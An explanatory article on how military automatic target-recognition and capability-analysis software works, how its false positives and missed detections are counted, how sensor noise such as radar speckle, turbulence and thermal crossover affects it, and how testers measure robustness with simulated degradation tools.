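# Testing the reliability of military target-recognition and capability-analysis AI under sensor noise

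## What do these systems do, and how are their errors counted?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, launcher or truck. The data can come from radar, infrared or ordinary cameras, or laser scanners. Capability analysis uses those detections and other intelligence to estimate what forces an opponent has, where they are and what they can do.

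Armed forces turned to such software because their sensors collect more imagery than people can look through. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports that seven image analysts and a supervisor needed about thirty minutes to produce one target report, while the radar planned for the Global Hawk drone was to cover 140,000 km² a day, roughly the area of North Korea. SAIP (Semi-Automated IMINT Processing, where IMINT is image intelligence) was a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built its recognition software. The project aimed to let two analysts and a supervisor produce a report in five minutes. SAIP is old, but its developers published error figures for each stage, so it is a good system to follow an image through.

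### From radar image to nominated target

Suppose a drone passes over farmland where a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood. The drone carries a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground by combining the echoes it receives along its path. It works at night and through cloud. In the image, the launcher is a small patch of bright pixels among millions of pixels from trees, fences, barns and tractors. Engineers use the term "clutter" for everything other than the target.

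*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical way of handling such an image to a 1993 Lincoln Laboratory system. Its designers, Novak, Owirka and Netishen, divided the work into pre-screening, discrimination and classification (*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*).

Pre-screening is fast and crude. For each pixel the software computes

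(X − μ) / σ

where X is the pixel's brightness, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in a ring of 80 cells around it. A gap between pixel and ring keeps the target itself out of the background estimate. If the result exceeds a fixed number K, the pixel passes. K is a threshold, the score above which the system reports a target, and the later stages have thresholds of their own. The method goes by the name of constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection, because a given K would let through the same share of background everywhere if background brightness followed a bell curve. In high-resolution radar images it typically does not, as Novak and colleagues acknowledged, so the rate drifts from place to place.

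The launcher passes, as do many barns and treetops. The discrimination stage works on a small, full-resolution cut-out, or "chip", around each of these objects. The software slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until it encloses as much radar energy as possible. It then measures how much the brightness varies inside the rectangle, how the brightest points are spread out, and what share of the total power comes from the brightest 5% of them. Vehicles return much of their energy from a few very bright points, while foliage spreads it more evenly. This stage removes most natural clutter but leaves most buildings and bridges.

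To classify each chip, the 1993 system compared it with stored reference images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, with 72 views of each. If no reference image matched with a score of at least 0.7, the system labelled the chip as clutter. Otherwise, it gave the chip the class of the best match. Without reference images of our launcher, such a system can only reject it as clutter or assign it to the wrong class.

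Across the three stages, false alarms on 5 km² of clutter fell from about 30 per square kilometre to 3 and then to 0.3. The stages also lost real targets. The share of vehicles under radar camouflage that the system retained fell from 82% after pre-screening to 75% and then to 70%, since no stage can recover a target that an earlier one has dropped. The share stayed at 100% for vehicles without camouflage, but this is weak evidence because the team had trained the system on those same vehicles and set the thresholds to give perfect results on them.

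Machine learning has since changed how the stages in this chain work more than it has changed their order. Neural networks now learn from examples the features that engineers once designed by hand. In older papers "detection" often meant pre-screening alone, but Zhou and colleagues note that it has come to include discrimination, so a detection figure from 1993 and one from last year may cover different stages. The output has changed little. Both SAIP and Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery, produce a list of objects, each with a location, a class and usually a score.

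Capability analysis turns a list of detected objects into an estimate of a force by adding the counts, the layout and a judgement about what the force can do. SAIP already automated part of this. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes a component that compared the distribution of detections with the known deployment patterns of units such as tank battalions. If a dozen tanks are in a familiar formation with the right support vehicles nearby, rather than scattered over a county, they are probably part of a unit, and an analyst can then reason about its supplies, reach and likely task.

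The US Army manual *ATP 2-01.3* (2019) includes a sample of the finished product, called a threat capability statement. The sample lists a brigade's equipment zone by zone, from T-90 tanks to water trucks. It also includes judgements that the artillery can affect targets out to 37 km, the air defences can protect out to 25 km, and a reserve force can interdict an airborne operation within 15 to 45 minutes.

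Errors grow along this path. If the system lists a truck as a howitzer, the count is off by only one, but a commander may now expect shellfire anywhere within 37 km of the truck, an area of about 4,300 km². The pattern of a group also affects how the system classifies each object in it. Novak and colleagues listed force-structure analysis among SAIP's means of reducing false alarms, presumably because a lone bright object in a field is less likely to be a tank than one of ten in a row. This should help more against stray rocks than against a row of parked farm machinery.

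The last link is target nomination, in which someone proposes an object as a candidate for attack. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, defines a target as any object of military interest. Targeting doctrine uses a narrower definition. The United States entered a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, to keep its own definition of a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat and is "considered for possible engagement or other action". The launcher on the analyst's screen is therefore a target only in the engineering sense. Under the procedure in *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, the staff adds it to a nomination list and opens a folder on it. Vetting, validation, listing and prioritization follow.

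### What counts as an error

To score any part of this chain, testers need ground truth, a record of what was really there that doesn't depend on the system under test. In a field trial, it might come from a GPS transponder on each vehicle. A transponder does not show which pixels belong to the vehicle, so an analyst marks them by eye. *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls the result "image truth" and treats it as expert opinion, which can contain errors. Marking is difficult when smoke hides part of a tank or looks like part of it, or when a vehicle is riding on a transporter. The testers also have to agree on scoring rules. For example, if a military truck is a target, they must decide whether a report of the civilian version counts as a hit or a false alarm. Some tests avoid this decision by using a "don't care" class that doesn't affect the score.

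Once the scoring rules are agreed, counting errors is simple. In an invented test of 1,000 image chips, 100 show launchers and 900 show something else. The system reports launchers in 99 chips, and 90 of those reports are correct.

| | Launcher | Other object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as launcher | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Not reported | 10 | 891 | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Machine-learning papers call this recall or sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets, 9 of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, 90 of 99, or 91%. Accuracy is the share of all chips that the system classifies correctly, 981 of 1,000, or 98.1%.

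Accuracy makes a system look better than the other figures do, and it is the least useful of them. Software that never reported a launcher would still score 90%, because it would be right about all 900 other objects. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack is 99.99999% accurate but useless. Precision is closer to what an analyst wants to know, but it depends on how common the targets are, and in most landscapes far fewer than one in ten objects are launchers.

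Each of the nine false positives could be either a report where there is no vehicle or a report that gives a vehicle the wrong class. Published figures do not always include both. In SAIP's end-to-end test on 30 km² of countryside, the pre-screener found 95% of the targets along with 905 false objects. Discrimination reduced this to 90% of the targets and about 30 false objects, and classification to 80% and 3 false objects. Novak and colleagues reported the last result as 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. In a separate test, they showed the classifier two vehicles that were not in its library, which it should have marked "unknown". It labelled 110 of 194 images of one of them, the HMMWV light utility vehicle, as a vehicle in its library, most often the M113 personnel carrier. An HMMWV labelled as an M113 is a false positive for a commander counting personnel carriers, but the figure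 of 0.1 excludes such errors because it counts only clutter.

False alarms are counted per square kilometre because calculating a false-positive rate requires a number of non-targets to divide by, and open country does not consist of countable objects. One common workaround is to divide the image into target-sized tiles and treat each one as an opportunity for a false alarm. The rate then depends heavily on what is counted as a non-target. SAIP's three remaining errors give a false-positive rate of 0.3% when divided by the 905 false objects that reached the later stages, but 0.001% when divided by the 300,000 tiles of 10 by 10 metres that fit into 30 km².

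Measuring false alarms per square kilometre avoids the problem and lets a planner estimate how many false reports to expect. At 0.1 per square kilometre, a sensor covering 140,000 km² a day would produce about 14,000 false reports daily. This estimate assumes the countryside is the same everywhere, but Sisterson and colleagues found that the detector's false alarms varied widely with location, averaging 170 per square kilometre in their data. Very low densities are also hard to confirm. To verify a claim of 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would need ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes as not feasible.

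The abbreviation FAR, for false alarm rate, has more than one meaning in this literature. The textbook chapter uses it for false alarms per unit of area, time, image frame or viewing angle. Zhou and colleagues define it as false positives divided by all non-targets, which is the false-positive rate in the table above. In video, one rock in view can produce thirty false alarms a second or a single one, depending on the scoring rule.

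### Moving the threshold

The 99 reports in the invented test came from one setting of the threshold, and changing only that setting would change the results. With a lower threshold, the system might find 97 launchers and wrongly report 45 other objects. Detection probability would rise to 97% and the false-positive rate to 5%, while precision would drop to 68%. With a higher threshold, the system might find only 70 launchers and wrongly report one other object, for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 99%.

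The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed in the 1950s to evaluate radar, plots detection probability against false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A system that cannot tell targets from non-targets produces a straight diagonal. A better system's curve bows further towards the top left corner, where a system would find every target and raise no false alarms. Radar engineers often put false alarms per square kilometre on the horizontal axis instead. If two systems' curves cross, which system is better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable.

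Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, but reaching a higher curve takes better information. SAIP's discrimination stage scored each chip's resemblance to a target in two ways. With thresholds set to give 95% detection, one score left about 21 false alarms per square kilometre and the other left 12. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so each caught errors that the other missed. Using both reduced false alarms to about 1 per square kilometre, while detection fell to 90%.

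The right point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing it, because a missed launcher and a tractor wrongly reported as a target count equally. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers earn their bonus for catching attacks. They therefore train it with a heavy penalty for every missed attack, which leads to many more false alarms and may make the detector useless on a real mission. The bend in the curve, where the trade-off between the two errors looks best on paper, may also be the wrong point for a given mission.

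A ROC curve is also specific to the data used to produce it, so a threshold that gave 1% false positives on one set of images may give a different rate on another.

### Verification and validation

Testers therefore keep two jobs apart. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it serves its intended use. If the contract for the launcher-finder demanded 90% detection and at most 1% false positives on the 1,000 chips, the system passes verification. Validation takes in whether those were the right numbers to demand, and whether the chips resemble the places where the system will work. The Department of Defense applies the same pair to the data: verification covers whether the labels are correct, and validation whether the images represent the mission. (The word has other uses nearby. Machine-learning engineers call the images on which they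 tune a model "validation data", and in targeting, validation is one of the steps after nomination.)

SAIP's radar was to cover 2.3 km² a second and deliver a scene about once a minute. Sisterson and colleagues calculated that this left each of two analysts an average of two minutes per scene. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, a scene of about 138 km² would contain about 14 false reports, so an analyst would have under nine seconds for each, even with no real targets to look at. A test on recorded images can verify the false-alarm rate, but testing whether people can work at that pace and still pick out the launcher requires analysts at the screen.

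## How does sensor noise cause errors?

A threshold that works on clear images may fail in haze or with a poorer radar, because the same launchers, barns and tractors then get different scores and some of them cross the threshold. One reason the scores change is sensor noise, the random variation that the sensor and the signal's path to it add to the measurement.

Engineers measure noise relative to the signal with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average strength of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Noise typically changes a pixel by 1% at a ratio of 100, and is as large as the signal at a ratio of 1.

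### Cameras

A camera counts particles of light, or photons, which arrive at random even when nothing in the scene changes. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N.

Suppose that in daylight each pixel of a bare field collects 10,000 photons, and a launcher parked there is 5% brighter. The launcher adds 500 photons against a random variation of 100, so it stands out clearly. At dusk, with 100 photons per pixel, it adds 5 photons against a variation of 10, so a single pixel is not enough to distinguish it from the field. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that photon noise comes from the light itself, so better electronics would not help. A longer exposure would collect more photons but blur anything that moves.

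The electronics also add noise when they convert the collected charge into a number. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) models this read-out noise as a bell curve whose width does not depend on the brightness of the scene, with further terms for banding and rounding errors. A read-out noise equal to 10 photons is negligible in daylight, when the photon noise is 100. At dusk, the photon noise is also 10, and adding the read-out noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to about 7. Cooling the sensor reduces read-out noise. Combining neighbouring pixels into one larger pixel also helps in the dark, but the block size that suits a dark part of the image can erase fine detail in a bright part, according to *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025).

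Blur spreads the light of a small object over its surroundings, so the object loses contrast and its outline softens. Air turbulence blurs images because pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts. Vibration of the aircraft or satellite adds to the blur. From an orbit of 617 km, a wobble of one millionth of a radian moves the line of sight by about 0.6 m on the ground, which is more than one pixel for a satellite with 0.5 m pixels. Averaging many frames removes the grain but leaves the blur.

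*Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation* (Sánchez-de-Miguel, Mercado-Martínez et al., 2026) simulated turbulence on overhead images of ships and ran two neural-network detectors on them. Under very weak turbulence, the share of ships that YOLOv8 found fell from 90% to 61%, while RetinaNet found 77% with or without it. Turbulence four times as strong lowered YOLOv8's share by less than two more points. The shares fell to 38% for YOLOv8 and 69% for RetinaNet only under the strongest turbulence. The ships were evidently still visible in the mildly distorted images, since RetinaNet still found them. YOLOv8 may have missed them because it had trained on sharp images and even slight blur was new to it. The study counted only missed ships, so it does not show whether the blur also caused false detections.

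Thermal infrared cameras work in the dark because they record the heat that objects give off, but they depend on a temperature difference between the target and its background. A launcher that has stood in the sun may be much warmer than the grass at noon, then match it for a while in the evening as both cool. Engineers call this match in temperature thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) found that a detector missed 38% of drones without crossover and 65% with it. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two sets of images, such as the size of the drones.

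A model in *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) links temperature to recognition. The finest detail that the camera can resolve is

f = ln(ΔT / a) / b

where ΔT is the temperature difference that remains after the air has absorbed part of the radiation, and a and b describe the camera. Multiplying f by the target's angular size gives N, the number of light and dark bar pairs that would fit across the target and still be distinguishable. The probability of recognition is then

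P = r^E / (1 + r^E), with r = N / N₅₀ and E = 2.7 + 0.7r

where N₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recognition succeeds half the time. Doubling the distance halves N, which takes the probability from 50% to 11% even before the extra air weakens the contrast. If ΔT falls to a, then f is zero and recognition fails at any distance. Engineers developed models of this kind for people looking at a screen, so the exact percentages need not hold for software.

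### Radar speckle

Radar images have a kind of noise, called speckle, that ordinary photographs lack. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out waves that are in step with one another, and each pixel records the combined echo from one small patch of ground. A patch of grass contains many blades, stones and clods at slightly different distances from the radar, so their echoes come back out of step. The echoes reinforce one another in some patches and largely cancel in others, which makes even a uniform field look like a scatter of bright and dark grains.

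Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling*, write the brightness of a pixel as

y = x · n

where x is the brightness that the ground would have without speckle and n is a random number with a mean of 1. Speckle multiplies the signal because it consists of the signal's own echoes. If the ground reflects twice as much energy, the bright grains become twice as bright and the gaps between bright and dark grains double too.

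For a patch with many small reflectors, n follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that n exceeds k is e^(−k). The standard deviation equals the mean, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 however bright the ground is, and a more powerful transmitter does not raise it. Extra power reduces only the effect of the receiver's thermal noise, which the radar simulator in *SynSAR* (2026) adds as a separate step.

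The exponential distribution also has a long upper tail, so the CFAR pre-screener lets through more of the background. With K set to 3, the threshold is three standard deviations above the average of the surroundings. The test would let through 0.13% of a background that followed a bell curve, but it lets through 1.8% of a uniform field with full speckle, about 14 times as much.

Speckle affects man-made objects less in some places than others. Where flat metal surfaces meet at right angles, they reflect the radar wave straight back, and this one strong echo overwhelms the many weak echoes that combine at random to cause speckle. The brightest points on a launcher are therefore nearly free of speckle. On its dimmer parts, speckle can hide fine texture and add features that do not exist, as *FSCE* (2026) notes. Most of the recognisers compared in *Light-ResKAN* (2026) lost accuracy as radar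 images were multiplied by stronger artificial speckle.

Engineers reduce speckle by averaging several independent measurements, or "looks", of the same ground. With L looks, n follows a Gamma distribution:

p(n) = L^L · n^(L−1) · e^(−Ln) / Γ(L)

When L is a whole number, Γ(L) is (L−1)!, and when L = 1 the formula reduces to the exponential distribution. The mean is 1 for every L and the variance is 1/L, so the standard deviation relative to the mean is 1/√L, and halving it requires four times as many looks.

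| Looks averaged | Relative variation | Share of a uniform field that passes at K = 3 | Pixel size after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8% | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.6 m |
| 16 | 25% | 0.5% | 1.2 m |
| 400 | 5% | 0.2% | 6 m |

The last column shows how much resolution is lost when the looks come from neighbouring pixels of an image with 0.3 m pixels. At 400 looks the field is smooth, but a 12-metre launcher is only two pixels long.

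These figures are also somewhat optimistic. A radar spreads each echo over several samples, so neighbouring pixels share part of their speckle, as *Spatial phase coherence and its applications to masking and adaptive neighborhood sizing* (2026) describes. Averaging 16 of them therefore gives fewer than 16 independent looks. Averaging images from different times preserves the resolution, but it works only if the scene has stayed the same, and launchers may move between images. Software can also filter out speckle, though Fracastoro and colleagues point out that no clean radar images exist to use as correct outputs when training a neural network.

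### From noise to false positives

An invented recogniser that gives each object a single score can illustrate how noisy pixels cause false positives. Non-targets score 0 on average and targets score 4. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system reports any object that scores above a threshold of 2.33. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average non-target score, so 1% of non-targets exceed it. It is 1.67 standard deviations below the average target score, so the detection probability is 95%.

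If noise doubles the standard deviation to 2 and nothing else changes, the threshold is only about 1.17 standard deviations above the average non-target, so 12% of non-targets exceed it. The threshold is also 0.84 standard deviations below the average target, so detection drops to 80%. In a test with 100 launchers and 900 other objects, false positives would rise from 9 to about 110, and the share of correct reports would fall from 91% to 42%.

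False positives grow twelvefold while detection falls by only a sixth, because the threshold is far out in the tail of the non-target scores, where a little extra spread causes a large proportional increase in the number of scores that pass it. The effect is greater for systems with stricter thresholds. If a threshold lets through one non-target in 100,000, doubling the spread would raise that rate to about one in 60.

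| Change to the recogniser | False-positive rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| Noise doubles the spread | 12% | 80% |
| Noise doubles the spread, threshold raised to 4.65 | 1% | 37% |
| Noise doubles the spread, average of four independent scores | 1% | 95% |
| Average target score falls from 4 to 3, spread unchanged | 1% | 75% |

Raising the threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the system then misses almost two thirds of the targets. A CFAR pre-screener raises the threshold automatically, because it scales it to the measured spread of the background. Noise then causes missed launchers, which an operator who watches only the number of false alarms would not notice. Averaging four independent scores halves the spread and restores the original performance.

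The example assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that noise widens both curves equally without changing their averages. Speckle has a longer tail than a bell curve, which can push more non-targets over a high threshold. Blur and thermal crossover lower the average target score by pulling targets' scores towards those of the background. This causes more misses but no extra false positives, as the bottom row of the table shows.

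*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector of images that someone has altered to fool a classifier. The detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered images. Adding mild random noise to unaltered images left that rate at about 1%, but noise four to eight times as strong raised it to 12%. A trial under mild noise alone would not have shown that the threshold fails badly under stronger noise.

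### What averaging cannot fix

The four causes of error are random noise, clutter, distribution shift and deliberate deception. Of these, averaging reduces only random noise.

Suppose a barn with a metal roof and square corners resembles a vehicle closely enough to score 3 on average in the invented recogniser. With a standard deviation of 1, the system reports the barn as a target 75% of the time. Averaging 16 independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 but raises the rate of false reports to 99.6%, because the averaged score stays closer to 3, which is above the threshold.

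The barn is an example of clutter, which causes more errors in some scenes than in others. Lenhard and colleagues found that 1% of their detector's reports were false over water, but 11% were false in front of buildings, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones. Clutter can also change during the day. In the thermal survey flights of *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), the sun heated the ground and produced more spurious sources as the day went on, so flying in the early morning was better for avoiding false positives. A recognition system may be able to tell the barn from the launcher with better features or a second type of sensor, but not with more pictures of the same kind.

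Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A new camera, snow on the ground or an unfamiliar viewing angle can cause it. When Lenhard and colleagues ran detectors on a set of thermal images, 3% of detections were false for the detector trained on images from the same set, compared with up to 76% for a detector trained on other data. Noise can itself be a distribution shift if the training images were clean, which may be what happened with YOLOv8 and the ships. In that case, training on noisy images could help, even though new images would still be noisy.

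Opponents can also deceive sensors deliberately. A decoy launcher with metal corners and a heater can produce the same radar and thermal signals as a real one, and averaging only makes the image of the decoy clearer. Zhou and colleagues also list camouflage, electronic countermeasures and small changes to an image designed to mislead a neural network. Jamming with random signals is a borderline case, since averaging reduces its effect but the opponent can turn up the power. Testers can measure how often random noise causes an error and expect a similar rate under similar conditions, but they can't assume this for decoys because an opponent can build more of whichever kind works.

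### When scores move less regularly

A neural network's scores may not follow two bell curves, and noise can do more than widen the curves. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tested a person detector on photographs degraded in 17 ways, including noise, blur and fog. The threshold that best balanced misses against false reports was about 0.27 for clean images and 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. With the clean-image threshold, the detector found 51% of the people across all conditions, and 89% of its reports were correct. Adjusting the threshold for each image raised the share of people found to 57% but more than doubled the number of false reports per image.

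Degradation thus mostly lowered the scores assigned to real people, so the added errors at a fixed threshold were mainly misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study of road-scene detectors that found the same pattern. The invented recogniser, in which false positives grew fastest, is therefore a poor guide to how a particular network will behave. The network's developers have to measure both misses and false positives.

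Scores also do not always fall gradually. *ContextShift* (2026) changed the surroundings of objects in photographs, and most objects either kept almost the same high score or got no matching detection. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the lost objects, but it cannot recover an object for which the network proposed nothing. Small changes inside the camera can have a similar effect. Lenhard and colleagues show a thermal video in which the detector lost a drone that was still visible after an abrupt change in contrast, apparently caused by the camera's automatic adjustment.

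Speckle can also mislead a network during training. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song et al., 2026) considers networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Even a network that predicted the true brightness x of every pixel would have an average squared error of x²/L, because the measured image contains speckle. Training pushes the network to reduce this error, and with limited data it may do so by memorising speckle that will not appear in the next image of the same place.

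Noise can also produce confident wrong answers. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026) tested several classifiers of stars and other celestial objects. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, all of them gave high probabilities to increasingly wrong answers. One likely reason is that many classifiers must divide a total probability of 100% among the classes they know. If those classes are tank, launcher and truck, the network has to classify a speckled patch of field as one of the three, and it can give that class a probability of 95%.

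## How can a recogniser be tested under noise?

A network's scores can respond irregularly to noise, so testers have to measure its errors at each noise level. Field trials give the best evidence, but drone flights can't cover every combination of haze, dusk, vibration and range. Testers therefore add simulated noise in steps to a limited set of field images.

### From operating envelope to breaking point

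A test starts from the operating envelope, the stated range of sensors, weather, angles, terrain and targets for which the developer claims performance. For an invented launcher-finder, the envelope might be one model of drone camera, heights of 1 to 3 km, visibility of at least 5 km, light down to dusk, and farmland without snow. This determines how much noise the test has to include. In NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the software company Kitware recommends ranges that match real deployments over arbitrary sweeps of numbers. (NRTK is the Natural Robustness Toolkit, Kitware's open-source package for such tests.)

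Before seeing any results, the testers should then write down what they will accept, such as a detection probability of at least 85% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Otherwise, seeing a false-positive rate of 7% can make that rate look more acceptable. The limits depend on the task. Kitware gives the example of a 2% drop in accuracy, which might not matter for counting vehicles but could matter for identifying threats.

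Testers also fix the score threshold, using images kept out of the test. If they pick the best threshold at every noise level, they measure performance that no operator can obtain, because picking it requires the ground truth. The difference can be large. For the person detector that Becker and colleagues tested, the best threshold for clean images was far too high for heavily pixelated ones. If a system adjusts its own threshold, as a CFAR pre-screener does, the testers fix the rule for adjusting it.

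Next, the testers collect field images of launchers and of the barns, tractors and trucks that could be mistaken for them. They record independent ground truth, as well as visibility, distance and camera settings, which they later use to place real images on the same scale as simulated ones. Most of the images should be as clean as possible, because software can add realistic noise but can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

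The testers now add noise in steps and run the unchanged recogniser at each step. The table shows the invented recogniser's results as noise widens the spread of its scores while its threshold stays at 2.33.

| Standard deviation of scores | False-positive rate | False reports among 900 non-targets | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 9 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 2.6% | 23 | 92% |
| 1.4 | 4.8% | 43 | 88% |
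| 1.6 | 7.3% | 65 | 85% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 110 | 80% |

The false-positive rate crosses its limit of 5% at a noise standard deviation of about 1.42, while detection stays above 85% until about 1.61. The system therefore fails at 1.42, but a tester who checked only detection would have passed it up to about 1.61. If 1.42 corresponds to a visibility of 8 km, the developer's claim that the system works at 5 km is wrong, and the developer has to improve the recogniser or narrow the envelope.

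Real curves are less smooth. Kitware warns of "performance cliffs", where a small change in conditions causes a sudden drop, so it makes sense to test at smaller steps wherever a curve is steep. Some effects also depend on chance. RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, simulated up to 275 water drops on a drone's lens and found that the result depended on both the number of drops and where they landed. They recommend repeating such tests with several random patterns.

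The curve is so far a prediction from simulation. To check it, the testers collect new images with the real camera at a few points, perhaps one in clear air and one on either side of the limit. Suppose the curve predicts 4% false positives at a visibility of 9 km, but the recogniser produces 9% on the real images. The simulation then underestimates the error rate in the region that decides whether the system passes. Checking a rate of 4% takes far fewer images than checking one of 0.01%. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) also combines extensive simulation with live testing and with analysis to validate the models.

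### Simulating the camera

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded software for simulated testing, which is described in Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*. The office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme for shared AI testing tools. Some of NRTK's alterations are simple, such as brightening an image. The more realistic ones use pyBSM, the Python Based Sensor Model, which LeMaster and Eismann published in 2017.

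pyBSM treats an existing photograph as a perfect view of the scene and calculates what a given camera would have recorded under given conditions. As pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* explains, the calculation follows the light from the scene through the atmosphere and the lens to the detector. Turbulence, the lens, vibration and the size of the pixels all weaken fine detail more than coarse detail. For each of them, an optical transfer function gives the share of contrast that survives at a level of detail f. The shares multiply:

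H(f) = H_turbulence(f) · H_lens(f) · H_vibration(f) · H_pixel(f)

If the four shares are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for detail the size of a launcher's wheels, they multiply to about 0.32, so the camera records the wheels with 32% of their original contrast. The turbulence term depends on how strong the turbulence is near the ground, the wind at altitude, and the camera's height and distance. Haze is a separate setting, with options that include visibilities of 23 km and 5 km.

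The program then converts the light into electrons. It adds noise from the random arrival of photons, from dark current (electrons that collect in a pixel even without light) and from read-out. It cuts off any signal above the pixel's capacity and rounds the rest to the nearest brightness level the camera can store.

An engineer can measure most of these inputs or find them on a data sheet, which is the main advantage over adding noise by eye. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes pyBSM as more robust than simply adding noise, blurring the image and reducing its contrast. Unrealistic inputs still give unrealistic images. The pyBSM guide gives a read-out noise of 1.0 to 3.7 electrons for one Sony sensor, but the sample pictures in NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* use 500,000 electrons for "light" noise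 and 10 million for "heavy". These values make the effect easy to see, but a tester who copied even the "light" setting would be simulating more than 100,000 times the Sony sensor's noise.

A separate library from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, 2025), handles the scoring. It defines standard interfaces for a model, a dataset, an image alteration and a metric, so testers can replace one without rewriting the others. At each noise setting, MAITE alters the images, runs the model on them and compares the model's outputs with the ground truth. It needs only those outputs, so testers could use it on a contractor's product without seeing how it works inside.

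The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the scoring software sorts the model's reports from most to least confident, works down the list calculating precision as more of the real objects are found, and averages the results. The mean over all classes is the mAP. In the common version, mAP50, a report counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

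The computation needed to test every combination of settings grows quickly. Checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* notes that three settings with five values each require 125 passes through the whole dataset. Varying one setting at a time would take about 15 passes, but it would miss cases where conditions such as haze and vibration together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis added haze to one drone photograph in 30 steps, from a factor of 0 to 2.7. The detector's mAP fell almost in a straight line, reaching zero at about 2.5. It had already lost small and distant objects at about 1.0, and they concluded that flying in haze above 1.5 would require countermeasures or further training. The haze factor is a software setting, so a pilot can't use that limit until someone establishes what visibility in kilometres it corresponds to.

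The demonstration uses the same model's detections in the clean photograph (5 people, 15 cars, a motorcycle and 2 trucks) as its "ground truth", which a real test must not do. The score therefore measures whether the model keeps giving the same answers, right or wrong. If a model mistook a barn for a launcher in both clear air and haze, this method would count the false positive as a success.

### Does the simulation match a real camera?

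NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes how much Kitware had checked by the end of February 2026. Kitware had verified that the code performs the intended calculations, gives the same output on repeated runs, and works with MAITE. It was still collecting real degraded images to compare with simulated ones. Benchmarking on real-world data and independent validation were also in progress. Kitware planned to compare simulated and real long-range video of people, with known atmospheric and camera settings, in March.

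NRTK thus had good evidence of verification but much less of validation. Kitware recommends it for early screening, comparing models and finding weaknesses, but advises against using it for certification, as a model's only validation, or to predict real-world performance precisely. pyBSM also has a 2018 validation paper by LeMaster and colleagues, cited in its *Introduction*. But a sound sensor model does not guarantee that a recogniser will make the same errors on simulated images as on real ones.

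Software that simulates noise and blur can apply them in the wrong order. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the detector adds noise, so the lens does not blur the noise. If a tester adds noise first and then blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to a third of its strength. Kitware gives noise and blur as an example of effects that software may not reproduce correctly when it applies them in separate steps. Starting with an ordinary photograph causes a similar problem, because the photograph already contains the noise and blur of the camera that took it.

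*Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes* (Lyu, 2022) describes a direct check of simulated images. A real box lit by a measured light source was photographed, the same camera and box were simulated, and the two sets of images were compared numerically. Agreement between them supports the accuracy of the simulated pixels. For a recogniser, testers should also compare detection probability and false-positive rate on matching real and simulated images, since a network may react to differences that barely affect an image's overall noise statistics.

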